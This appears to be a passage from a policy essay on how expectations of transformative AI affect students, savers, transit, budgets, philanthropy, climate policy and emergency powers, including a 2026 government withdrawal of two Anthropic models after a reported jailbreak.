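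Shikoh Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Half worried that AI would hurt their job prospects, and 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey included only enrolled students, so it missed those who had left.

Total enrolment shows no sign that students are leaving college in large numbers. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) finds 0.6% more undergraduates in the United States than a year earlier, though there has been a big change in what they study.

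| Change in enrolment, autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year undergraduate programmes | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year undergraduate programmes | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate programmes | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Students who move from computing to health are still planning for the long term. They may have picked a career that they expect to last longer, and many health professions take years to enter.

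It is also unclear how much of the fall in computing enrolment comes from forecasts about AI. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that companies are hiring fewer beginners as software developers, and students can react to that without any opinion about AI's future. Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found a 12.9% drop in new computer science undergraduates a year earlier, and lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of an even larger fall in total master's enrolment. The association also found 1.2% more new undergraduates on a broader measure that appears to include other computing degrees, so some students may have chosen a related subject instead. Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%* cites a survey by the careers site Handshake in which 64% of pessimistic computing students named generative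 AI as a reason, but that figure excludes students who weren't pessimistic.

Students have misjudged the demand for programmers before. After the dot-com crash, when many Americans also expected programming jobs to move abroad, the number of new computer science students at leading departments fell by about half between 2000 and 2007. Those who enrolled anyway graduated into a long boom. The pessimists may be right this time, given how much code AI already writes. But if they are wrong, employers won't notice the shortage until around 2030, when the students now choosing other subjects would have graduated in computer science.

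### Savers

In January 2026 Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because AI and robots would end scarcity and "it won't matter". Fortune (2026) notes that nearly all financial professionals advise the opposite. The economist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist, also rejects the advice in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), arguing that even AI can't suspend "the basic laws of economics". Musk has a huge audience, but the fact that he gave this advice doesn't show that anyone followed it.

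Suppose a 35-year-old can save $5,000 a year and earn 4% after inflation. If she starts now, she will have about $280,000 at 65. If she follows Musk's advice for ten years, spends the $50,000 she would have saved, and then changes her mind and starts saving at 45, she will have about $149,000.

If Musk is right and she has saved, she will have given up that $50,000 of spending, but she would hardly miss it in a world without scarcity. If he is wrong and she hasn't saved, she retires with $131,000 less and may need it badly. So expecting abundance is a weak reason to stop saving unless she is almost sure it will come. Expecting extinction is a stronger reason, because if it happened she would never get to spend the money.

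Expecting transformative AI may even be a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over people's work and each household's share of the income depends on how much wealth it owned when the technology arrived. In the model, households that expect this compete to build up wealth beforehand. Nobody knows whether AI's gains would be divided this way, but anyone who thinks they might be has a reason to save.

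### Distress

Fear of the future can hurt people even if they don't change their plans. The belief itself harms them very directly, since halting AI tomorrow wouldn't restore the sleep they have already lost to worry.

Pollsters have measured concern about AI far more often than distress, and the two are easy to confuse. Most of the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival are presumably not very distressed. The American Psychological Association measured something closer to distress in its 2025 stress survey, in which 57% of adults called the rise of AI a significant source of stress, up from 49% a year before. But the question doesn't separate fear of extinction from fear of losing a job or being fooled by a fake video, and some of those worries are about AI that already exists.

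In 2024, Joud Alkhalifah and colleagues reported in *Frontiers in Psychiatry* that 96% of 300 people surveyed about AI expressed a fear of death. A figure that high probably reflects the questionnaire more than any effect of AI. A better model is a 2021 survey in which Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 young people in ten countries whether their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives, and 45% said yes. Asking the same question about AI each year, followed by one about which outcome people feared, would show how much of the distress about AI comes from expecting it to be transformative.

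### Driverless cars and public transport

The value of a railway is even more sensitive to $h$ than the value of a degree. If a line takes eight years to build and then runs for fifty, it is worth about 27 years of service when $h$ is 2% and about 4 years when $h$ is 10%. So a city council that expects driverless cars to replace trains soon has a good reason not to build a railway.

In the 2010s many people in the industry encouraged councils to expect this. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi app Lyft, predicted in 2016 that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2018 Emily Badger reported in the New York Times that opponents of large public transport projects in Indianapolis, Detroit and Nashville were arguing that buses and trains would soon look antiquated.

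Nashville voted that May on a $5.4 billion plan for light rail, faster buses and a tunnel under the city centre. It lost by 64% to 36%. Driverless cars were one of several arguments against it. The plan needed higher taxes, some residents feared that rising rents would drive them out, and the mayor who championed it had resigned over a scandal two months earlier. Americans for Prosperity, which campaigned against the plan, opposes tax rises for public transport whether or not cars can drive themselves, so the driverless-car argument may have been a pretext for some campaigners. The number of votes it changed is unknown.

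In November 2024, about two-thirds of Nashville's voters approved a smaller, $3.1 billion plan focused on buses, pavements and traffic signals. Driverless taxis still weren't carrying passengers there, but in 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, announced that it would start a service in the city in 2026. Those who had predicted driverless cars in 2018 were right about the technology, but the city's bus passengers had waited six more years for improvements.

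A working driverless taxi also doesn't make a railway worthless, because it takes up as much road as any other car. The National Association of City Transportation Officials estimates that a lane of ordinary car traffic carries 600 to 1,600 people an hour and a dedicated bus lane 4,000 to 8,000. Driverless taxis might well replace the bus in a small town with empty roads, but they could worsen congestion on a crowded road into a large city.

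### Public budgets that count on AI

Governments can also spend money they expect AI to bring in. California relies heavily on income tax from rich residents, who earn more when technology shares rise. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst, who advises lawmakers on the budget, warned that enthusiasm for AI was inflating this revenue and forecast a deficit of about $18 billion. Two months later Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a budget with a deficit of about $3 billion. Much of the difference arose because only the analyst had allowed for a fall in share prices. If the losses of autumn 2026 last, the state may have to cut services it has already promised.

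In March 2025 Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, announced plans to cut the running costs of government departments by 15% by the end of the decade, and cited AI as one way for fewer staff to do the same work. If the software comes late, departments will still have smaller budgets, and people will wait longer for a passport or a benefit decision. The government also wanted the cuts because it was short of money.

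Official forecasters have been more careful. In early 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. That estimate may prove much too low, but if it does, the government will have more money than it planned for.

The larger temptation for governments is to let public debt keep growing, expecting AI to make it affordable. For example, a government might owe 100% of GDP and each year spend 3% of GDP more than it collects, before paying interest.

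| Real growth | Real interest rate on the debt | Debt after ten years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 136% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 115% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 125% |

Doubling growth helps a great deal if interest rates don't change. But by the saving argument, with $\gamma = 0.5$, two extra points of growth raise the real interest rate by one point, which cancels about half of the benefit. The debt doesn't shrink in either case.

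Investors may share some of the hope. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Howard Kung and colleagues suggesting that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds look safer. That would help explain why yields fall around model releases. The investment firm PIMCO also thinks "improved fiscal expectations" could hold interest rates down. A government that can borrow more cheaply because lenders expect an AI boom has less reason to fix its finances before the boom arrives. However, long-term real yields are near their highest since 2010, so the US government is not borrowing cheaply now.

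## Attention and money drawn away from other problems

A government that lets its debt grow because it expects AI to pay it off is neglecting a problem it already has. Some critics of the AI industry think expecting AGI leads people to neglect many other problems too. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) accuses believers in AGI of glossing over social problems, wanting to abandon other useful work, and excusing AI's carbon emissions by claiming that AGI will solve climate change.

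Talk about future AI might make people care less about the harm AI does today. It might also take money and talent from causes such as global health, or give governments and companies an excuse to put off problems they expect AI to solve. These claims need different kinds of evidence. For example, an opinion experiment can show whether people worry less about biased algorithms, but not what happened to a foundation's budget.

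### Concern about the harm AI does now

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan writes that people debating extinction aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm controls. He thinks regulation has had the same focus. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour, but its strictest requirements applied to developers of very large models.

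These critics also doubt that AGI is close, but their complaint would hold even if it arrived in 2028, because the warehouse worker needs protection now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings of existential risk affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

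The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How serious immediate harm would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
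| How likely immediate harm is within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction in both experiments. Their effects on concern about immediate harm were mixed, and most were too small to distinguish from chance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

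Only the drop of 0.42 fits the critics' complaint. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it did not appear in the larger June experiment. The unweighted average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so the headlines may have distracted people slightly, but a large effect looks unlikely.

However, the participants read five headlines once, while the public has had years of such coverage. They could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence that individuals don't get distracted, but don't show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

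Some evidence about legislators comes from *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which analysed reports by AI committees in 18 American states. None of the reports discussed the danger of AI pursuing its own goals, while 48% of the research papers in the comparison did. The committees treated many present risks superficially. They wrote more about AI's benefits than about any kind of risk, so if something distracted them from present risks, it was probably the hope of economic growth.

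In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. They note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He signed a narrower safety law a year later. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

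Swoboda and colleagues also cite Biden's executive order as evidence that politicians did pay attention to bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan cites the same order for the opposite conclusion. Both describe it correctly, because an order can mention a problem without requiring anyone to fix it. A better test would compare the enforceable duties governments created for present harms with those they created for future harms, and the number of officials they hired to enforce each.

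People who expect AGI to bring wealth and power pose a clearer political danger than people who fear it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it. The ban would have blocked many protections against present harms. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate it, though companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want it anyway.

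Present harms can also go unstudied for reasons unrelated to AGI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction to AI and the loss of skills, points out that companies first address the risks that the law already covers or that affect their profits. Harm to users' mental health is also harder to identify than a racist answer from a chatbot.

### Where donors' money went

If expecting AGI takes money from other causes, the shift should be easiest to see in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Its donors have long supported both malaria charities and AI safety. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

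Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One reason it gives for the increase is the growing possibility of transformative AI within a few years. As recently as March, the foundation had warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

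The foundation did not cut its global health funding to make room for AI. It had planned to give $175 million in 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply. In July it raised this to $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, as it reports in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

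The same seems to be true of the wider movement. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that its total giving grew from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025. The share for reducing global catastrophic risks, which include AI, rose from about 20% to 30%. Global health received about half of the 2025 total, or $1 billion. It could have received at most about $960 million in 2024, which is everything that didn't go to catastrophic risks. These figures are rough, but global health very probably gained money while work on catastrophic risks gained more.

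Shifts in funding between causes are easy to misjudge. An earlier analysis, *Historical EA funding data*, first reported that AI and similar priorities were reducing funding for global health in 2025, then withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied data on missing grants.

Both budgets could grow partly because the AI boom is making donors richer. Moore expects a wave of new donors and mentions Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who pledged a tenth of his income to charity as a student. Coefficient Giving increased its health spending mainly because it expects much more money from its main donors and others in later years. It gives transformative AI as a secondary reason to spend on health sooner. If AI makes the world far richer, poor countries will need less charity later, so a donor with a fixed sum does more good by spending it now.

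This plan could also cause harm if the expected money doesn't come. The foundation warned in July that the money depends on "extremely volatile assets", and AI shares have since fallen sharply. A charity might hire 200 vaccinators in 2026 because it expects new donors in 2028. If those donors lose their fortunes before then, the charity would have to dismiss the vaccinators, and families who relied on them would lose the service, though the children vaccinated in 2026 would still be better off.

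Smaller causes that get less notice than global health may be losing money and attention to AI. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* says that several groups studying other global catastrophes have shrunk, including one that plans how to feed people after a disaster such as nuclear war. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its $34 million to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. But Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far this year. Fear of AI may have contributed to the increase, since AI could make it easier to design a dangerous virus.

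### Careers

A career is harder to split between causes than money is. A foundation that becomes richer can give more to every cause it funds, but a biologist who moves into AI safety leaves her old field.

The career advisory service 80,000 Hours used to recommend work on many problems. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and would list jobs unrelated to AI only if they met a higher standard. It admitted that problems other than AI "will be more neglected", but it kept its old articles online and recommended other advisers for people interested in animal welfare.

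In the announcement, 80,000 Hours originally referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI more likely between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The new strategy can still make sense on the later timeline, since people who start retraining now would be more useful in 2033 than in 2027, but a complete halt to research on other careers is somewhat harder to justify.

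Nobody seems to have counted how many people changed careers because of this advice. Some would have moved into AI anyway, for the pay. Coefficient Giving's update on its AI work describes a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Some theorems may go unproved as a result, although AI can now prove many itself.

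### When a shift does harm

Moving money from one cause to another does harm only if the money would have done more good where it was. In July, Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for health grants, which now have to save a year of healthy life for about $100 instead of about $50. A million dollars in grants that meet the new standard therefore saves at least 10,000 years of healthy life.

Suppose a donor moves that million to AI safety. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, and each lost 35 healthy years, the total loss would be 280 billion healthy years. A grant that lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by one in 28 million would do as much good as the health grant.

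A hypothetical research project would lower the risk by one in 10 million if dangerous AI arrived within ten years, and would be useless otherwise.

| True chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years | Healthy years saved by the AI grant | Healthy years saved by the health grant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| 36% | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 5,600 | 10,000 |

A donor who believes the figure is 50% should move the money out of health. If the true figure is 20%, the move would result in 4,400 fewer healthy years on average, lost mostly by young children in poor countries. If the donor believes the figure is 20% and it is really 50%, leaving the money in health would result in 4,000 fewer healthy years than moving it.

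The one-in-10-million figure is the weak point of this calculation. Researchers can't test it in a trial, as they can the number of deaths a bed net prevents, because the catastrophe has never happened. An optimistic donor could choose a figure ten times as high, and a sceptic could choose zero. Donors who also count future generations would get a far larger value for the AI grant, however small its chance of success. Both the claim that AI safety has deprived the poor and the claim that it obviously hasn't depend on a guess about this figure.

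The good that the next million dollars would do also matters more than the good done by the average million. As a field gets more money, its best projects get funded and the remaining ones do less good per dollar. Coefficient Giving therefore tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in one field as in any other. If it succeeds, moving a little money between fields makes almost no difference, while moving a lot does harm.

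### How small the spending on AI safety is

Government aid cuts have reduced global health budgets far more than any shift towards AI. Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) quotes the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's figure of $39.1 billion for international health aid in 2025. According to Think Global Health (2025), this was a fall of 21%, mostly because the United States cut its contribution by more than $9 billion. If Coefficient Giving had moved all $351 million of its AI safety money to health that year, it would have replaced less than 4% of the American cut.

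Health aid is still falling, and OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) projects that rich countries' direct health aid will reach its lowest level in almost two decades. Donor governments have many reasons for the cuts, including debt and defence spending, and don't seem to have cited AGI.

AI safety also gets few resources compared with AI development. The five large technology companies in Wachter and Wachter's estimates were on course for $755 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 750 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety. Some of that capital spending is for ordinary cloud computing, and other donors and the AI companies also fund safety work. But Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

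So AI safety may be more seriously neglected than the problems it draws attention and money from. If Christiano's estimate of the takeover risk is even roughly right, a world that spends hundreds of dollars on building AI for each dollar on making it safe is probably spending too little on safety. The ratio alone doesn't prove this, because a field can lack people who could use more money well. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that trained staff are scarcer than money.

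### Leaving climate change to AI

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who also chaired a US government commission on AI, told a Washington conference in October 2024 that the world wouldn't meet its climate goals anyway. He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". AI Now objects that this makes climate change look like a problem waiting for a technical fix, when much of the difficulty is in securing political will and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs in a 2024 essay, but he didn't suggest that anyone should wait for AI to do so.

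Schmidt has a reasonable case about AI's own emissions. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that generating it emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.5% of emissions from energy. The report projected that data centres would use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. It also calculated that existing AI tools, if widely adopted, could cut energy emissions by about 5% in 2035. That is nearly three times what data centres would emit even in the agency's high-growth scenario.

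The forecasts may be too low, because technology companies have roughly doubled their capital spending since then. The agency also warned that such wide adoption is not guaranteed. Even so, strict limits on data centres would do little for the climate if the same AI helped run power grids and factories more efficiently.

Putting off cuts to the other 99% of emissions would be a much bigger mistake. People emit about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Suppose that without new AI, governments could steadily cut this to zero over 30 years, and that transformative AI would let them eliminate whatever remained within ten years of its arrival.

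| Total future emissions, billions of tonnes | AI arrives in ten years | AI never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now | 490 | 630 |
| Wait ten years, then start | 630 | 1,050 |

Waiting leads to more emissions whether or not AI arrives. The extra 420 billion tonnes in the last column would warm the world by about 0.19°C, according to the central estimate of the UN's climate panel. If AI does arrive, waiting still adds 140 billion tonnes, or about 0.06°C.

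By waiting, governments save the cost of early emissions cuts. An economy transformed by AI might easily afford to take the carbon back out of the air later. At $100 a tonne, removing 420 billion tonnes would cost $42 trillion, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year. But that wealth couldn't bring back people who had died in heatwaves in the meantime, and if transformative AI never arrives, the money for removal may not be there.

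Expanding renewable power takes more than new inventions. In 2023 the International Energy Agency counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable power projects waiting for a grid connection. AI might speed up the engineering studies these connections need, and could well design better batteries, but people still have to build the power lines and persuade local residents to accept them.

There is little evidence that any government has slowed its climate policy because it expects AI to solve climate change. The United States began leaving the Paris climate agreement again in January 2025, and Congress cut short tax credits for wind and solar power that July. But President Trump had already announced a withdrawal in 2017, long before AGI became a common topic in Washington. Although his April 2025 order promoting coal mentions the electricity that AI data centres will need, he had promised during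 his 2016 campaign to bring back coal.

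## Emergency powers, restrictions and violence justified by expected AI

President Trump has also used emergency powers to keep coal plants open. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close, his energy secretary used a law written for wars and sudden shortages of electricity to order it to keep running. Such orders last up to 90 days, and the secretary renewed this one repeatedly. By the end of September, the plant's owner put the net cost at $80 million, which it expected customers across the region to pay.

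A presidential order that April had named AI data centres as a cause of surging electricity demand, and officials say winning the AI race requires plentiful power. But the Michigan order relied mainly on a warning about that summer's supply, so the expected race explains at most part of the decision.

Trump's officials hope for a victory, while others who want extraordinary measures fear a catastrophe. Both groups can argue that the stakes are too high for ordinary limits on government.

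### Why enormous stakes seem to justify anything

As with a safety test, a measure that lowers the chance of damage $L$ by $\Delta$ is worth taking when $\Delta L > C$, where $C$ is the loss it causes. When $L$ is the death of all 8 billion people, lowering the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, so a government could defend a curfew that killed 1,000 people. If $L$ is instead the value of reaching superintelligence before China, a government could use the same formula to excuse seizing land or suspending labour law. Like donors to AI safety, officials have to guess at $\Delta$ and can choose a number that gives the answer they want.

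The formula also compares a measure only with doing nothing. In this invented example, a catastrophe would do damage of 1,000,000.

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Outside tests of the strongest models | 2% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Licences for every large computer | 1.9% | 19,000 | 6,000 | 25,000 |

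Licensing looks much better than doing nothing, but it is worse than testing. Courts in many countries make a similar comparison when a government restricts people's rights, asking whether a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. But if testing cut the risk only to 4%, its total would be 41,000, and the government should choose licensing even though it is stricter.

Any assessment of emergency powers should include the chance that officials will abuse them. The powers may last a long time, because if AGI hasn't arrived by the date officials forecast, they can say that the restrictions worked or that AGI will come a little later.

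### Controlling computers to control AGI

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that belief in AGI distorts how governments regulate digital technology. AI runs on the same kinds of chips, networks, data and software as the rest of computing. A government that wants to prevent an all-powerful machine may therefore feel it has to supervise who owns computers, who trains models and who publishes code, whereas it could make medical software safer by regulating that software.

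Mueller also calls AGI an illusion, a claim that is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. But his warning about control doesn't depend on it, because a government can overreach in trying to stop AGI even if AGI really is coming.

In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom wrote that if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this might require watching everybody all the time. He imagined people wearing cameras and microphones around their necks. He was working out what such an invention would imply, and did not recommend making these devices.

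People who want strong controls on AI reply that the controls can be narrow. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings visible by satellite. Governments restrict enriched uranium without licensing all of chemistry, and they could restrict the largest training runs without restricting personal computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban on such runs because he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. If he is right, a ban would do far less harm than it would prevent.

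This is a good reply for the first few years of a ban. But if engineers halve the number of chips needed for a dangerous model each year, a rule that starts with clusters of 100,000 chips has to cover those of about 3,000 after five years. The longer a ban lasts, the closer it comes to the general control of computing that Mueller fears, unless researchers use the time to make the technology safe.

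### The language of the apocalypse

*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, compares talk about AGI to religious prophecy. It contrasts Yudkowsky, who wants regulation to hold off the end of the world, with the investor Peter Thiel, who warns that fear of AI will itself lead to a global tyranny. In Lindsay's account, the defence against that tyranny is surveillance and military competition. The two men's opposite fears can therefore both lead to drastic measures.

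Lindsay points out that both stories help people sell things. Defence contractors benefit if officials fear a Chinese victory, and big AI companies may benefit from safety rules that small ones can't afford to follow. He calls this exaggeration "securitization", international relations scholars' term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would normally refuse.

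Lindsay is right about the incentives, but we can't judge the size of the threat from them. Some of his other arguments are weaker. He accuses a book co-written by Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt of contradicting itself because it predicts that AI will bring both order and chaos, and he says that any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The book may be describing two possible futures, just as a forecaster might say that a hurricane could hit or miss. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. Anyone that confident would reject nearly every precaution, which can be as harmful as accepting every one.

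### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but only selected cyber defenders could use Mythos, which answered far more questions about hacking.

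On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. The next afternoon, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from accessing them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

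The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned for everybody the next day, but Mythos returned only for American organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, replied that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted,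 though Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

**Present or expected capabilities.** Officials mostly cited what the models could already do. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer security, perhaps within weeks. None of the reported reasons involved AGI or superintelligence, and officials would have had the same reason to act if all AI progress had stopped on 11 June. Nobody had reported a harmful attack, so they were acting on a forecast, but it was about what hackers would do with existing models. The withdrawal is therefore a poor example of harm from expecting *transformative* AI.

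Expectations may matter more in what came next. An official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can't treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

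The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing models in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. They also can't tell whether it deals only with hacking abilities that models already have. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the withdrawal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of two further dangers, loss of control and automated research. A framework that covered those would rest much more on expectations about future AI than one limited to existing hacking abilities.

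It is unclear whether security was a pretext for the export controls. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, told his followers he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were extreme national security hawks. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the controls.

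Officials said other models hadn't reached Mythos's level. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* disputes how large the gap was, citing British government tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and an earlier preview of Mythos did so in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model was better, and Mythos 5 may have been more capable than the preview. The government's later request to OpenAI suggests that it wasn't only trying to punish Anthropic, but dislike of the company may still have made officials quicker to act.

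Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export law covers what Anthropic's customers were doing. A customer abroad sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model itself, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. The department could reply that a rival with enough of those answers can train its own model on them. The department's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as Russia and China, but it barred all foreigners. One company had sued by 23 June.

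Some opponents of the withdrawal are open to the government having the power to withdraw a model. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that fiercely criticises Trump, concedes that another administration might have done the same in June. It wants Congress to consider letting presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. An article in War on the Rocks adds that without a permanent review body, decisions depend on companies' unverified claims, as they did in June, when Amazon's claims conflicted with Anthropic's.

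The harm from the withdrawal itself was probably modest. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products for those 18 days, though some defenders lost their best tool for finding security flaws.

### What a long restriction would cost if the danger never came

A restriction that lasts for years could do far more harm. If it delays all of AI's economic benefits by a year, people lose about one year's worth of the eventual gain. Economists disagree widely about the size of that gain. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of all work by value, and would cut the cost of that work by an average of 14%. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI, if widely adopted, could raise world output by 7% over ten years.

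In an American economy of about $30 trillion, delaying AI's benefits by a year would cost roughly $200 billion on Acemoglu's estimate, or $2.1 trillion if the United States gained the 7% that Goldman estimated. Both estimates are based on AI as it was in 2023, so today's systems may produce much larger gains. However, a ban on models stronger than today's would still let people use existing ones, and a 30-day test would delay the benefits by at most a twelfth of a year.

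Restricting AI could delay treatments that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI led to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. But a year without stronger models would delay the treatments by a full year only if finding drugs were the slowest step. If clinical trials and hospitals are slower, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, the delay would be shorter. A government could also exempt medical research, unless the danger lay in the same general abilities that make a model useful for that research.

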